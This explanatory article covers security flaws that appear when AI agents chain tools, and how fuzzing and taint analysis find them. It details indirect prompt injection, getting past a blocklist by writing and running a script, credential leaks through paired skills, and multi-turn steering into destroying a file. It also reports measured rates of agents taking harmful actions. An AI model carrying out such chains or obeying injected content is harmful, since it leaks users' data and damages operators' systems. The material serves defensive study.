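# Security vulnerabilities that appear only when AI agents chain several tools, and how they are found

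## How agents use tools and how software is tested for security flaws

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function the model can request by name, such as a web search, a file write or a shell command. Agents write software, handle email and query company databases, usually by making several calls in a row. Tools that each behave acceptably on their own can, when called in sequence, run an attacker's code, leak private data or destroy files. Researchers call this weakness a multi-tool vulnerability. To find one, they use methods from two older parts of software security. Data-flow analysis tracks how data moves through a program, and fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

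### The agent loop

The model only produces text. When that text includes a structured request to call a tool, an ordinary program around the model carries out the request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The program runs any calls and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. A quick question may take one or two rounds, while restructuring part of a codebase and updating its tests can take dozens of calls.

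GitHub documents the same loop for its command-line agent and says the model receives the full history on every pass, including all earlier tool calls and their results. One tool's output can therefore affect the arguments of any later call, even if no developer connected the two tools.

A trace is the record of one run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as a sequence of calls τ = (c₁, …, cₖ) followed by a final reply, where each call cᵢ pairs a tool name with a set of arguments. Security testers need more detail, so the traces in *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) also include the model's reasoning, the value each tool returned, and whether the call succeeded, failed or timed out.

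One of Yagubyan's examples of a multi-tool task is to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up the meeting that the budget review email proposes. With invented details, the trace could look like this:

| Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| search_email | "budget review" | A message from Dana Ortiz, proposing Thursday at ten |
| find_contact | "Dana Ortiz" | Dana's email address |
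| create_event | Thursday, 10:00, Dana's address | Event created |

The user mentioned neither Dana nor Thursday. The model took the name it used in the second call from the first result, and the details it used in the third call from the first two results. Calls linked in this way form a tool chain. A carrier is whatever holds the data between two calls. Here the carrier is the conversation, but it can also be a file, a database record or the state of a browser.

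The code does not fix the order of those calls, which can change even when the user repeats the request word for word. Yagubyan gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences. Yagubyan also scored the similarity of each pair of runs. The score was one minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The average was 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments were less similar, at 0.69 on a comparable scale. When two runs diverged, the first difference came within the first two calls 60 per cent of the time.

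Yagubyan tested older models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, at a temperature of 1, a common default for the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The effect persists in newer models and at lower temperatures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever users can set it. The agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied their order. Even at temperature zero, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can change the outcome. One harmless run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless, and a tester who sees a harmful run has to repeat it to learn whether it was a fluke.

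### Tool schemas, MCP servers and skills

The model chooses among tools by their schemas, which are short descriptions in a fixed format. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of a weather tool whose schema contains a name, a display title, a sentence on what the tool does, and a list of parameters. The parameters are a location, which is required, and a temperature unit, which defaults to metric. Software can check a call against the schema, but only for its form. A parameter that takes text accepts any text, whether it came from the user or from a stranger's web page. Tools also have side effects, such as overwriting a file, updating a record or sending a request, and these change what later calls find.

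Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, and it may run on the user's own machine, as a server for local files does, or on an outside company's platform. The agent software connects to each server separately, then merges all their tools into one list for the model. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes the tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without further direction. In the July 2026 version, servers no longer keep a session open between calls, so a server that needs to keep information between calls returns an identifier, which the model later passes back as an argument. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download the main software kits nearly half a billion times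 a month. At that scale, tools from developers who don't know of one another can easily end up in the same list.

A skill packages a procedure rather than a single function. The open format's site, Agent Skills, defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and runs the scripts or opens the other files as needed. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor and OpenClaw among the agents that work this way. A skill has whatever permissions the user has granted the agent. If the user has told the agent always to allow a certain shell command, a skill can have the agent run it without another prompt. The paper distinguishes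 malicious skills, which their authors made harmful on purpose, from vulnerable skills, which were written in good faith but contain a weakness that someone else can exploit.

### Sources, sinks and taint

The terms used to describe injection flaws come from web applications, which had these flaws long before agents existed. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, an introduction to automated code analysis, uses the example of a page that looks up a user. The page takes a username from the web request, pastes it into the text of a database query and runs the query. A visitor who sends a fragment of query language instead of a name can change what the query does, and so read or alter other people's records. The web request is the source, the point where data that an attacker can influence enters the system. The call that runs the query is the sink, an operation that does damage if such data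 reaches it. Every site with a database needs such a call, so the flaw is the open path from source to sink, not the sink itself.

Simple data flow analysis follows a value only as long as it stays the same, so it stops following the username when the program pastes it into a longer string, which is a new value. Taint analysis marks data from a source as tainted, along with everything derived from it. In the example in GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, if x is tainted and the program computes y = x + 1, then y is tainted too. The mark stops at a sanitiser, a step that makes the data harmless, for instance by neutralising characters that have a special meaning in a query. The analyser reports any tainted data that reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser.

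The method depends on the analyser having an accurate map of the program. GitHub notes that some behaviour is determined only when the program runs, including which function a given line will call. Agents routinely have this problem because the model picks the next tool at run time.

Wu and colleagues sort the sinks in agent tools into five types, all familiar from web security:

| Type | The sink | What attacker-influenced data can do there |
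|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Passes text to the operating system as a command | Run programs on the machine |
| Code injection | Evaluates text as program code, as Python's eval() does | Run code inside the application |
| Server-side request forgery | Sends a request to a network address | Make the server contact internal machines that outsiders cannot reach |
| SQL injection | Runs a database query written in the language SQL | Read, change or delete records |
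| Template injection | Fills in a template, a text with placeholders | Run expressions of the template language on the server |

The fifth is probably the least familiar. Websites build pages by combining a fixed template with changing data. PortSwigger's *Server-side template injection* explains that the flaw arises when an attacker can insert template syntax into the template itself, where the server executes it. An agent can also do harm without any of the five flaws, for example by leaking data when it emails a private file to a stranger.

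### Fuzzing

Unlike taint analysis, which examines code without running it, a fuzzer runs the program. It starts from a set of valid inputs, called seeds, and mutates them by making small changes. It runs the program on each variant, keeps the promising ones as new seeds, and repeats. A traditional mutation can be as simple as flipping one bit of the input.

Fuzzers differ in how much they can observe. A black-box fuzzer records only what an outside user could see, which is the input and the response. A greybox fuzzer also collects partial information about each run, typically which parts of the code executed, and uses it to choose which inputs to mutate next. Directed greybox fuzzing favours inputs whose runs came close to a chosen line of code, with distance measured on a map of the orders in which the program's statements can execute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Make Agent Defeat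 Agent* that this suits injection flaws, because the tester knows the sinks in advance and only has to find a way to reach them.

A second version of GitHub's username page runs a fixed query for administrators, puts the username into the query for other logged-in users, and returns an error to everyone else. A black-box fuzzer that is not logged in gets the same error however it alters the name, so it cannot tell what to change. If one variant of the request carries a valid non-administrator login, a greybox fuzzer detects that new code ran and keeps that variant. A directed fuzzer aimed at the vulnerable query also ranks that variant above one that reached the administrators' branch.

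The fuzzer still needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding that something harmful happened. A crash was enough for many older bugs, but a successful injection often leaves the program running normally. Wu and colleagues wrote a separate oracle for each type of sink. The template injection oracle requires the effect of a test expression to appear in the finished text. The command injection oracle requires only that test data influenced the arguments of a call that executes commands. This second oracle is looser because it also counts commands that would have failed, which raises the number of flaws reported for the same software.

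Liu and colleagues prefer fuzzing to code analysis because a successful run produces an input that demonstrates the flaw, whereas code analysis can report paths that no input can follow. However, a fuzzer finds only the flaws it reaches, so finding nothing does not show that the software is safe. Flaws in agents are harder to reach because agents take ordinary language as input, and flipping a bit in an English sentence produces a typo far more often than a different request.

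### Two routes for an attacker

Hostile data can enter an agent through the person using it. Many companies host agents on their own servers and let the public use them over the web. Liu and colleagues assume that the developers are honest, the server is uncompromised, and the attacker is a user who sends crafted requests. The prompt is then the source, just as the web request was for the username page. If it reaches a sink, the attacker may be able to take over the server, delete other users' data or steal the key that gives the operator paid access to the model. Running the agent in an isolated container does not protect a key stored in the same container. The attack can also be local, when someone on a shared device uses an agent that has more privileges than they have. In both cases the attacker gains something only because the agent has privileges that the user lacks, so a user gains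 nothing by tricking an agent on their own laptop into running a command they could have typed themselves.

The other route is through content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a downloaded file, a database record or an email. An attacker can place instructions in this content, which is called indirect prompt injection. It works because tool results enter the same conversation as the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence from a web page as if the user had written it. Gandhi and colleagues describe skills that make this easier by telling the agent to execute commands it finds on a page, which gives control to whoever wrote the page. Content can also be hostile without containing instructions for the agent, such as an address or a script that the agent unknowingly passes to a tool that acts on it.

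The victim is usually different too. A malicious user attacks the agent's operator and the operator's other customers, while hostile content harms the agent's own user. In the calendar example, neither the user nor any of the three tools is malicious, but the model took the arguments for the next two calls from text written by Dana Ortiz, or by anyone able to send an email under that name.

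## What makes a vulnerability multi-tool

A vulnerability is multi-tool only if the harm depends on earlier tool calls as well as the last one. A trace that ends in harm often contains several calls, but sometimes the last tool would have done the same damage if the attacker had used it directly. A tester can find that kind of flaw by checking each tool separately.

### Three conditions

The definition concerns one chain of calls, one starting state of the system, one attacker with fixed privileges, and one specific harmful effect, such as the deletion of a file that the attacker has no right to delete. The chain exposes a multi-tool vulnerability if three conditions hold:

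1. The full chain produces the effect.
2. The last tool alone does not produce it from the same starting state and with the same attacker privileges.
3. No earlier tool alone produces it under those circumstances either.

Testers check whether the last tool could cause the harm alone with a comparison run called a sink-only control. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran such controls on vulnerable chains in MCP servers. They started each control from a clean state, because a script left over from an earlier run could let the last tool succeed by itself. They also varied the arguments, because an exact repeat of the chain's final call may fail only because it needs a file that an earlier call creates. They tried valid, repeated and encoded inputs, and none reproduced the harm in the 19 chains they had confirmed. Such tests can show that the last tool is enough but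 cannot prove that it isn't, since an untried argument might work. The controls tested only the last tool, so they do not establish whether an earlier tool would have been enough.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, apply the requirement to every part of the combination. They study pairs of skills, and neither skill may show the harmful behaviour when it runs alone. They also give the idea a formal version. Let C(s) be the set of capabilities of a skill s, and let G(s) be the set of all ordered arrangements of distinct capabilities from C(s). For two skills together, G(s₁ ⊕ s₂) contains every arrangement of capabilities drawn from either. The arrangements that exist only because of the combination are then

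E = G(s₁ ⊕ s₂) \ (G(s₁) ∪ G(s₂)).

If everything in G(s₁) and G(s₂) is safe, any unsafe arrangement must be in E. Suppose one skill can only read files and the other can only send network requests. E then contains two arrangements, reading then sending and sending then reading, and only the first can leak the file. Because the result follows directly from the definitions, a tester can use it to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often unsafe arrangements occur. The model also leaves out the arguments of each call and the starting state. It uses each capability at most once, so it cannot represent a chain that needs the same operation twice.

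### How one call depends on another

In a direct dependency, one tool's output becomes another tool's argument. A search tool returns a web address, for example, and a download tool takes that address as input. The model may trim or reword the value before passing it on.

In an indirect dependency, the data stays in a carrier until a later call uses it. An agent might save a script to disk and run it several steps later. Wu and colleagues also count search indexes and caches as carriers. The tool that stores the data and the tool that uses it need no matching inputs and outputs, and neither has to refer to the other in its code. The delay can be long. Gandhi and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which hostile text from a web page stayed in an agent's stored conversation history until another skill retrieved it.

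Enablement is a third kind of link, in which one call satisfies a precondition of the next. Zha and colleagues found an example in a server that lets agents control a browser. The agent opens an attacker's web page, clicks the page's button for choosing a file, and then calls the upload tool with the path of a private file. The first two calls make the upload possible but don't supply the path. In a sandbox test, the file reached the attacker's server. Enablement and data flow often occur together, as they do here, where the browser also holds the attacker's address. In a sample of 20 suspected chains, Zha and colleagues labelled 11 as having both.

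A precondition can also be a judgement the agent makes. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which one skill's output can make an agent more willing to take a risky step. In trust transfer, the agent relies on a security-review skill's endorsement when it installs something. In authorisation confusion, the agent treats a remark such as "this request appears documented" as formal approval. Neither requires an instruction from an attacker, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would not detect them.

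These cases do not fit neatly into a definition that asks whether the last tool does or does not cause harm. In the authorisation tests of Xie and colleagues, agents approved risky requests 15.7 per cent of the time without the misleading context and 27.0 per cent with it. The last step could go wrong by itself, and the earlier output made that more likely. A tester has to compare rates over many runs to measure such effects. Xie and colleagues accordingly write the risk of a path as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that the path, once followed, ends in harm. An endorsement can raise both probabilities by making the agent more likely to continue and less careful when it does.

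### Four test cases

Four examples show how the conditions work and where they become hard to apply.

| Case | Does the last tool alone do the harm? | Does an earlier tool alone do it? | Multi-tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a script, then run it despite a blocklist | No, if the blocklist has no other gap | No, if the system runs nothing from the folders the tool can write to | Yes |
| Search for a patch, download it, save it, run it | No, if the tool runs only saved files | No | Yes |
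| Search the web, then pass the result to an unrestricted command tool | Yes | No | No |
| Compress a document, delete the original, purge all archives | No | Yes, unless a check protects the only copy | Only with such a check |

**Writing and running a script.** Zha and colleagues describe a server with two tools. One runs shell commands but rejects any command containing a forbidden word. The other writes text to a file. The command tool checks the command's text but not the contents of the files it runs, so an attacker can write a forbidden operation into a script with the file tool and then run the script with the command tool. The dependency between the tools is indirect, with the file carrying the operation from one to the other.

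The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, suggests a competing reading. CWE's *Chains and Composites* describes an incomplete list of disallowed inputs as a weakness that can lead to command injection. On this reading, the whole flaw is in the command tool, and the file-writing tool is just one way to exploit it. A sink-only control, which tests the command tool alone from a clean state, can decide between the readings. If some other argument gets past the blocklist in that test, the command tool is vulnerable by itself. If none does, the attack needs both tools, even though the developer could still prevent it by changing only the command tool. Where a developer would fix a flaw therefore does not show whether it is multi-tool.

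The file-writing tool needs its own check. Many systems automatically run whatever is in certain folders, for instance at startup. If the tool can write there, one call may be enough to get the attacker's code executed without the command tool.

Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let whoever controls the downloaded page run code on the user's machine.

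Whether a vulnerability is multi-tool depends on what the last tool in the chain accepts. If it accepts only the path of a saved file, calling it from a clean state does nothing, because no hostile file exists yet. If it accepts program code as text, an agent could pass downloaded code directly to it, so the tool is unsafe even without the rest of the chain.

The number of calls the attack needs also depends on the attacker. Someone who can instruct the agent directly can have it save and run their own script, so they don't need the search or the download. An attacker who acts through a web page needs both, because those calls bring the page's contents to the agent. The three conditions rule out harm by any single tool, but they don't guarantee that every call in the chain is necessary. A tester who wants the shortest dangerous chain has to remove calls one at a time and rerun the rest after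 each removal.

**Feeding an unrestricted command tool.** Zha and colleagues also found servers whose command tool runs any string it receives without checking it. Suppose an agent passes text from a search result to such a tool. The trace has a source, a sink and a complete flow of data between them, much like the patch example. However, anyone who can call the command tool can get the same result in one call, so the flaw does not require the chain.

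The phrase "the same attacker privileges" is harder to apply when the attacker wrote the web page and cannot call the command tool. If it means that the attacker may only edit the page, a run without the search tool contains no hostile data and does no harm. Nearly every indirect prompt injection would then count as multi-tool, since some tool always has to read the hostile text first. A more useful control is to put the attacker's text directly into the last tool's arguments and observe what the tool does. Zha and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an attacker who can use all the server's tools.

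The last example comes from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), which studies attacks that spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking tool calls. An attacker with access to the agent asks it to compress a patent application to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything, and finally to clear out all archives because they are probably old downloads. This destroys the only copy of the document. All three tools work as intended, and their arguments are an ordinary file name and an ordinary file extension. A method that searches for hostile text on its way to a sink would find nothing unusual.

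The last tool in this example does not cause the loss alone, since purging the archives at the start would have left the document untouched. But deleting the original, one of the earlier steps, would have destroyed the only copy if done at the start. The chain is therefore necessary only if something, whether a rule in the tool or the model's own caution, stops the agent from deleting a document that has no backup. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with this much access could try simpler attacks in a single message, but they argue that defences catch such open requests more easily. If they are right, the attacker needs the compression step to get the deletion past a check.

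The two command tools show the same dependence on checks. The tool is dangerous by itself without a blocklist, but an attacker may need a second tool to get around one. A developer who adds an imperfect check can turn a single-tool flaw into a multi-tool flaw. The control run has to use the same checks as the full run, and its result applies only to that configuration.

### Broader definitions in the literature

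Wu and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a multi-tool vulnerability arises when combining tools creates an exploitable data flow from source to sink across several steps. They write that the unsafe behaviour does not come from one call in isolation, but they describe no comparison run that calls only the last tool. Their method also starts from tools whose own inputs can reach a dangerous operation, such as a function that executes a command. Some of these tools may be exploitable directly, as the unrestricted command tool is, so their count can include chains that only reach a flaw already present in one tool. Because the definition is based on data flow, it also leaves out the lost document, where the damage came from the order of legitimate operations.

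In the skills literature, Gandhi and colleagues define a related term, "composite vulnerability", as a weakness that arises when skills interact and that lets an attacker cause harm which none of the skills enables alone. The individual skills may be harmless or carry minor risks. In their example, a backup skill copies passwords and keys into an archive in a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. By itself, the backup skill keeps the keys on the machine, and the debugging skill uploads only diagnostic files. An attacker can publish the keys by getting the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill.

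To accept such a finding, Gandhi and colleagues require evidence on four points:

- One skill produces a value, some content or a claim.
- Another skill uses it to choose a target, grant an authorisation, determine an instruction or carry out an operation.
- The agent can carry it from one skill to the other without the user selecting or confirming it.
- The final operation goes beyond what the user authorised.

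The last point also covers leaks that involve no injection flaw. The four points do not include a stricter test, which is to run the final skill alone with the attacker's data. In one of the two composite vulnerabilities that Gandhi and colleagues found in public skills, a feed-monitoring skill brings an attacker's web address into the conversation, and a diagnostic skill then sends a stored access token to that address. The diagnostic skill appears to leak the token just as well when it receives the address directly. The vulnerability counts as composite because the diagnostic skill does not fetch the attacker's text itself, but by the stricter test the feed monitor only delivers the address.

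A skill packages a whole procedure, so a multi-tool vulnerability can also exist inside a single skill. CWE uses "composite" in another sense, for several weaknesses that must all be present at once for an attack to work. The backup and debugging skills, however, need not contain any weakness that a reviewer would record separately.

The broadest definition ignores the order of calls. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) assign each skill some of eight capabilities and flag a pair if their combined capabilities match a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data over the network. They treat these pairs as candidates because a match doesn't show that data can pass from one skill to the other. For an attack that downloads a program and executes it, they also ran a control that kept the request the same and changed only which skills the agent had installed.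 The model they tested complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when no skills were installed. The attack therefore didn't require the pair of skills, even though it consists of two operations in sequence.

### Jailbreaks, malicious tools and groups of agents

In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages so that the model produces something it would otherwise refuse to write. Such a jailbreak may involve no tools, whereas the patch example involves a chain of tool calls but only one message from the user. The attacks of Li and colleagues combine the two, using a series of messages to lead an agent through a series of tool calls.

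Running the tool calls without the model helps to distinguish a multi-tool vulnerability from a text-only jailbreak. When Zha and colleagues confirmed their chains, an analyst called the tools directly through the MCP interface and checked for the predicted effect. Because the chains worked without a model, the weakness was in the tools and their shared state. This method cannot show whether an agent would ever make those calls in that order. A text-only jailbreak can't be tested this way because the harm is the model's own output.

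A malicious tool that does the damage by itself is a simpler problem and does not meet the strict definition of a multi-tool vulnerability. *MalTool* (2026) uses the term "standalone malicious tool" for one that implements a single harmful function behind a name and description that make it look useful. Multi-tool vulnerabilities can arise even when every developer is honest, although an attacker can also publish a tool designed to exploit other tools.

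The definition also assumes that one agent makes all the calls. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the typical tool-using agent as a system with a single controller. When several agents work together, harm can also come from the messages they exchange or the tasks they delegate to each other. The relevant calls are then spread over several traces, so a tester who examines only one agent's trace may not see where the hostile data entered or what it eventually did.

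## Why tools that pass separate tests can be unsafe together

Security scanners for agent tools and skills mostly examine one item at a time. A set can pass every one of those checks and still contain a dangerous chain. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A test of one tool starts from a state of the system that the tester has fixed in advance.
2. Tools share state through carriers such as files and databases, so a call to one tool can change the state in which another runs.
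3. The model chooses the order of the calls at run time, so the link between two tools appears in no source file.
4. Some harmful effects need a state that another tool has to create.

A tool that does no harm when tested from a clean state may do harm after other tools have changed that state. Because tools share state, an agent will often call them in these changed states. The separate tests never covered those states, so passing them does not show that the tools are safe together.

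The command tool with a blocklist is enough to show that some harms depend on another tool's state, since it runs a forbidden operation only after the file tool has written a script. One example doesn't show how common dangerous chains are. Only measurements could support the stronger claim in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) that the risks of agents come less from individual calls than from the way tools, data flows and contexts combine.

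Separate tests would fall short even if the order of calls were fixed. The model's freedom to choose the order matters because it rules out an obvious alternative to testing, reading the code. In an ordinary program, one function calls another by name, and an analyser can follow the call. Zha and colleagues point out that the file tool and the command tool never call each other. Even with the complete source code of both, an analyser would find no connection between them in its call graph, the map of which functions call which. It would have to infer the connection from something else, such as one tool writing to a folder from which the other can run files.

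Permission checks have the same gap. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that is allowed to read a confidential document, summarise text and send messages to an outside address. The agent can pass every check and still send a summary of the document outside the company. They call this "permission laundering". *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with a database query tool and a tool for updating projects on GitHub, which are both acceptable alone. The danger arises when the agent queries the database and then puts the records into the external update. If the agent makes the update first, the update contains nothing from the query.

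### Counting the arrangements

Zhou and colleagues formally define E as the set of ordered arrangements of capabilities that exist only when two skills are together. E grows quickly even in a small case, such as when one skill can list folders and read files and another can format text and send network requests.

| Capabilities in the arrangement | First skill alone | Second skill alone | Both skills together |
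|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The two skills, with two capabilities each, have 4 arrangements each on their own and 64 together, so 64 − 8 = 56 exist only in combination. With three capabilities each, the number is 1,926. The number is smaller when the skills overlap. If two skills with two capabilities each share one, only 8 arrangements exist only in combination.

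Zhou and colleagues write Q for the set of safe arrangements and prove that safety carries over in one direction only. If every arrangement of the combined skills is in Q, then so is every arrangement of each skill alone, but the converse does not hold. They also prove that separate vetting cannot observe the unsafe arrangements that a combination adds:

(E \ Q) ∩ (G(s₁) ∪ G(s₂)) = ∅

Here G(s₁) and G(s₂) are the arrangements available to each skill alone. The equation is true by definition, because E is what remains after removing these arrangements. The theorem also assumes that a vetter considers only these arrangements, so it does not apply to a reviewer who asks what a network skill could do alongside a file reader.

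The theorem counts arrangements whether or not anyone could use them in an attack. If the only rule is that an agent must not read a file before it sends a request, 19 of the 56 new arrangements break it, even if the file is a public manual or the request has nothing to do with the file's contents. Wang and colleagues audited 200 cases in which the combined capabilities of two skills matched a forbidden pattern. After weighting the sample to represent all such matches, they estimated that only 18.2 per cent were real risks.

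*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without using order. The proof uses two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and a rule that u₁ and u₂ together make f available. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. Spera deliberately kept the example small and acknowledges that the underlying observation is old.

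Steps with joint preconditions, which need several things at once, are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent contained such a step (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The tasks were not attacks, so the figure does not measure how often these steps cause harm.

### Running unmodified skills together

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether unmodified public skills cause harm when combined. They collected 4,000 skills from two marketplaces, SkillHub and ClawHub, and chose eight harmful outcomes, including stolen credentials, hidden execution of an attacker's code and destructive changes to files. For each outcome, they divided the necessary capabilities into two parts and searched for a skill to supply each part. Neither skill could have all the capabilities by itself.

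This produced 70 pairs for each outcome, or 560 in total. An agent built on OpenClaw ran the pairs in an isolated sandbox with fixed tools and permissions. A run counted as harmful only if the outcome occurred in the sandbox, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply.

With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 27.9 per cent of runs ended in harm. The rate was lowest for destructive file changes, at 15.7 per cent, and highest for stolen credentials, at 38.6 per cent. The older GPT-4o-mini averaged 9.7 per cent. Much of that came from leaking the keys used to log in to remote machines, which happened in 42.9 per cent of runs. Its average for the other seven outcomes was 4.9 per cent.

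The prompts in this comparison helped the agent connect the two skills. In the credentials test, the prompt asked the agent to review a configuration file and then use a notification skill to check the connection to an outside address. The agent was supposed to report only whether the connection worked. The prompt did not ask it to send the file's contents, but it named the second step and supplied the destination. These rates therefore apply to someone steering the agent towards the harmful outcome, and should be lower for ordinary users.

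In another comparison, the researchers used prompts that contained only the ordinary task and varied how they chose the pairs of skills. Complementary pairs caused harm in 17.0 per cent of runs, pairs chosen because their descriptions were related to the harmful outcome in 7.1 per cent, and random pairs in 3.1 per cent. The prompts gave the same kind of guidance throughout, so the gap between 17.0 and 3.1 per cent is good evidence that the choice of skills matters. The random pairs are closer to the skills of a user who installs them for unrelated reasons, although people often install skills that are meant to work together.

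In one successful case, an environment loader read passwords and access tokens from a configuration file, and a webhook sender posted data to an outside address. The loader doesn't send anything. The sender posts whatever it receives, but an attacker who doesn't know the passwords can't supply them. The leak requires both reading and sending, although an agent that already has a file reader and a network tool might not need the loader or the sender.

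Zhou and colleagues ran three scanners on the selected skills, and each scanner passed about 98 per cent of them. The scanners inspect a skill's instructions and code for signs of danger, so passing a scan is weaker evidence of safety than passing a test that runs the skill with hostile inputs. Zhou and colleagues reported no runs with either skill alone, and none with all skills removed, as in Wang and colleagues' control. The experiment therefore shows that skills that pass separate scans can be involved in harmful runs, but not how many of those runs needed both skills.

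### A stricter test for each tool

The argument depends on the tester fixing the starting state. A critic can object that this is a fault in the test, and that a better test would cover every input and every prior state. Let t(s, x) be the effect of calling tool t in state s with input x. The stricter test rejects t if t(s, x) is harmful for at least one possible s and x. The command tool fails this test because, in one possible state, the disk contains a hostile script that the tool could run.

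The objection is correct for chains whose harm occurs at the sink. Whatever an agent does before the last call leaves the system in some state, and the stricter test includes that state, so it would catch all of these chains.

A test that rejected every tool that could cause harm in some situation would leave developers with almost no useful tools. It would reject any tool that runs a file, including those a programming agent uses to run tests and build software, because the file could be hostile. It would also reject a deletion tool because the file might be the only copy, and an email tool because the message might contain a secret.

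The test also gives the same result for systems with very different risks. In one system, the agent can run only scripts that an administrator installed, and no tool can change them. In another, the agent can write any script and then run it. To tell these systems apart, a tester must limit the test to states that can arise. Those states depend on what the other tools can do, so the tester has to analyse the whole set of tools.

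Even a much milder rule rejects many skills. Before looking at pairs, Wang and colleagues checked each skill alone against their ten forbidden patterns and flagged 869 of 1,520 (57.2 per cent). Some of these were errors, because the detector also reacted to words in a skill's description. But many useful skills match a pattern because they need to both read files and use the network.

This problem predates AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler let users choose a file for debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record statistics there, and that directory contained the billing records. When a user chose the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

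Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission. A test from before that change could not have found the problem. Hardy also considers what the compiler could have checked, and finds a problem with each option:

- It could not reject files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there.
- It could not reject the system directory by name, because the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Some users might also have legitimate access to it.
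- It could not reject only the billing file, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more.

The operating system's general rule for opening files had a similar problem. Each new restriction broke legitimate programs, and each new permission created security problems in previously secure programs. The rule eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

By the strict definition, the billing incident was not a multi-tool vulnerability, because the user needed only one request. It is relevant to the stricter test because a check at the point of damage has to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, and the component doing the damage may lack the information to do so. The compiler received only a file name and could not specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's.

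### A property that survives connection

A tester could look for a property that stays true when systems are connected, instead of imagining every state. Military computer security researchers studied this in the 1980s because they wanted to stop users with low clearance from learning secrets, even when many separately verified components worked together. McCullough defined such a property in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and followed it with *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, illustrates the argument with an example of two machines.

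Each machine exchanges secret messages until a public stop signal, then publicly reports whether it has handled an odd or even number of them. It can send secret messages of its own at any time. Each machine is secure in the sense that someone who sees only the public signals learns nothing about the incoming secret messages, because an unseen outgoing message could have changed whether the count was odd or even.

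The machines can be connected so that each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and both stop at the same signal. Both then count every message that passes between them, so their announcements must match if no other messages arrive. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer learns that at least one secret message came from outside, which neither machine would have revealed alone.

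The machines passed a test called deducibility security. It requires that nothing a low-clearance user sees can rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. A stricter property, restrictiveness, does survive connection. To define it, call two states equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and treat sequences of inputs or outputs as equivalent if their public parts match. A restrictive machine then meets three requirements:

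- It accepts any input in any state.
- Equivalent inputs take equivalent states to equivalent states.
- If it can produce some output from one state, it can produce an equivalent output from any equivalent state, and the resulting states are also equivalent.

The machine that receives the stop signal as an input fails this test. A secret message just before the signal changes the machine's announcement, and the machine cannot send another message to hide the change. Brackin and colleagues prove that any two restrictive machines form a restrictive system when connected.

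The composition argument therefore shows only that a set of tools can be unsafe even if each one behaves harmlessly from one starting state. Restrictiveness can still support a guarantee based on separate components because it constrains what each component does in every state. However, it covers only the disclosure of secrets, so it would not stop an agent from running a hostile script or deleting the last copy of a file.

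It would also be hard for an agent to satisfy. An agent that reads private email and then posts on a public site would have to write the post without any influence from the email, even though the email is still in the conversation.

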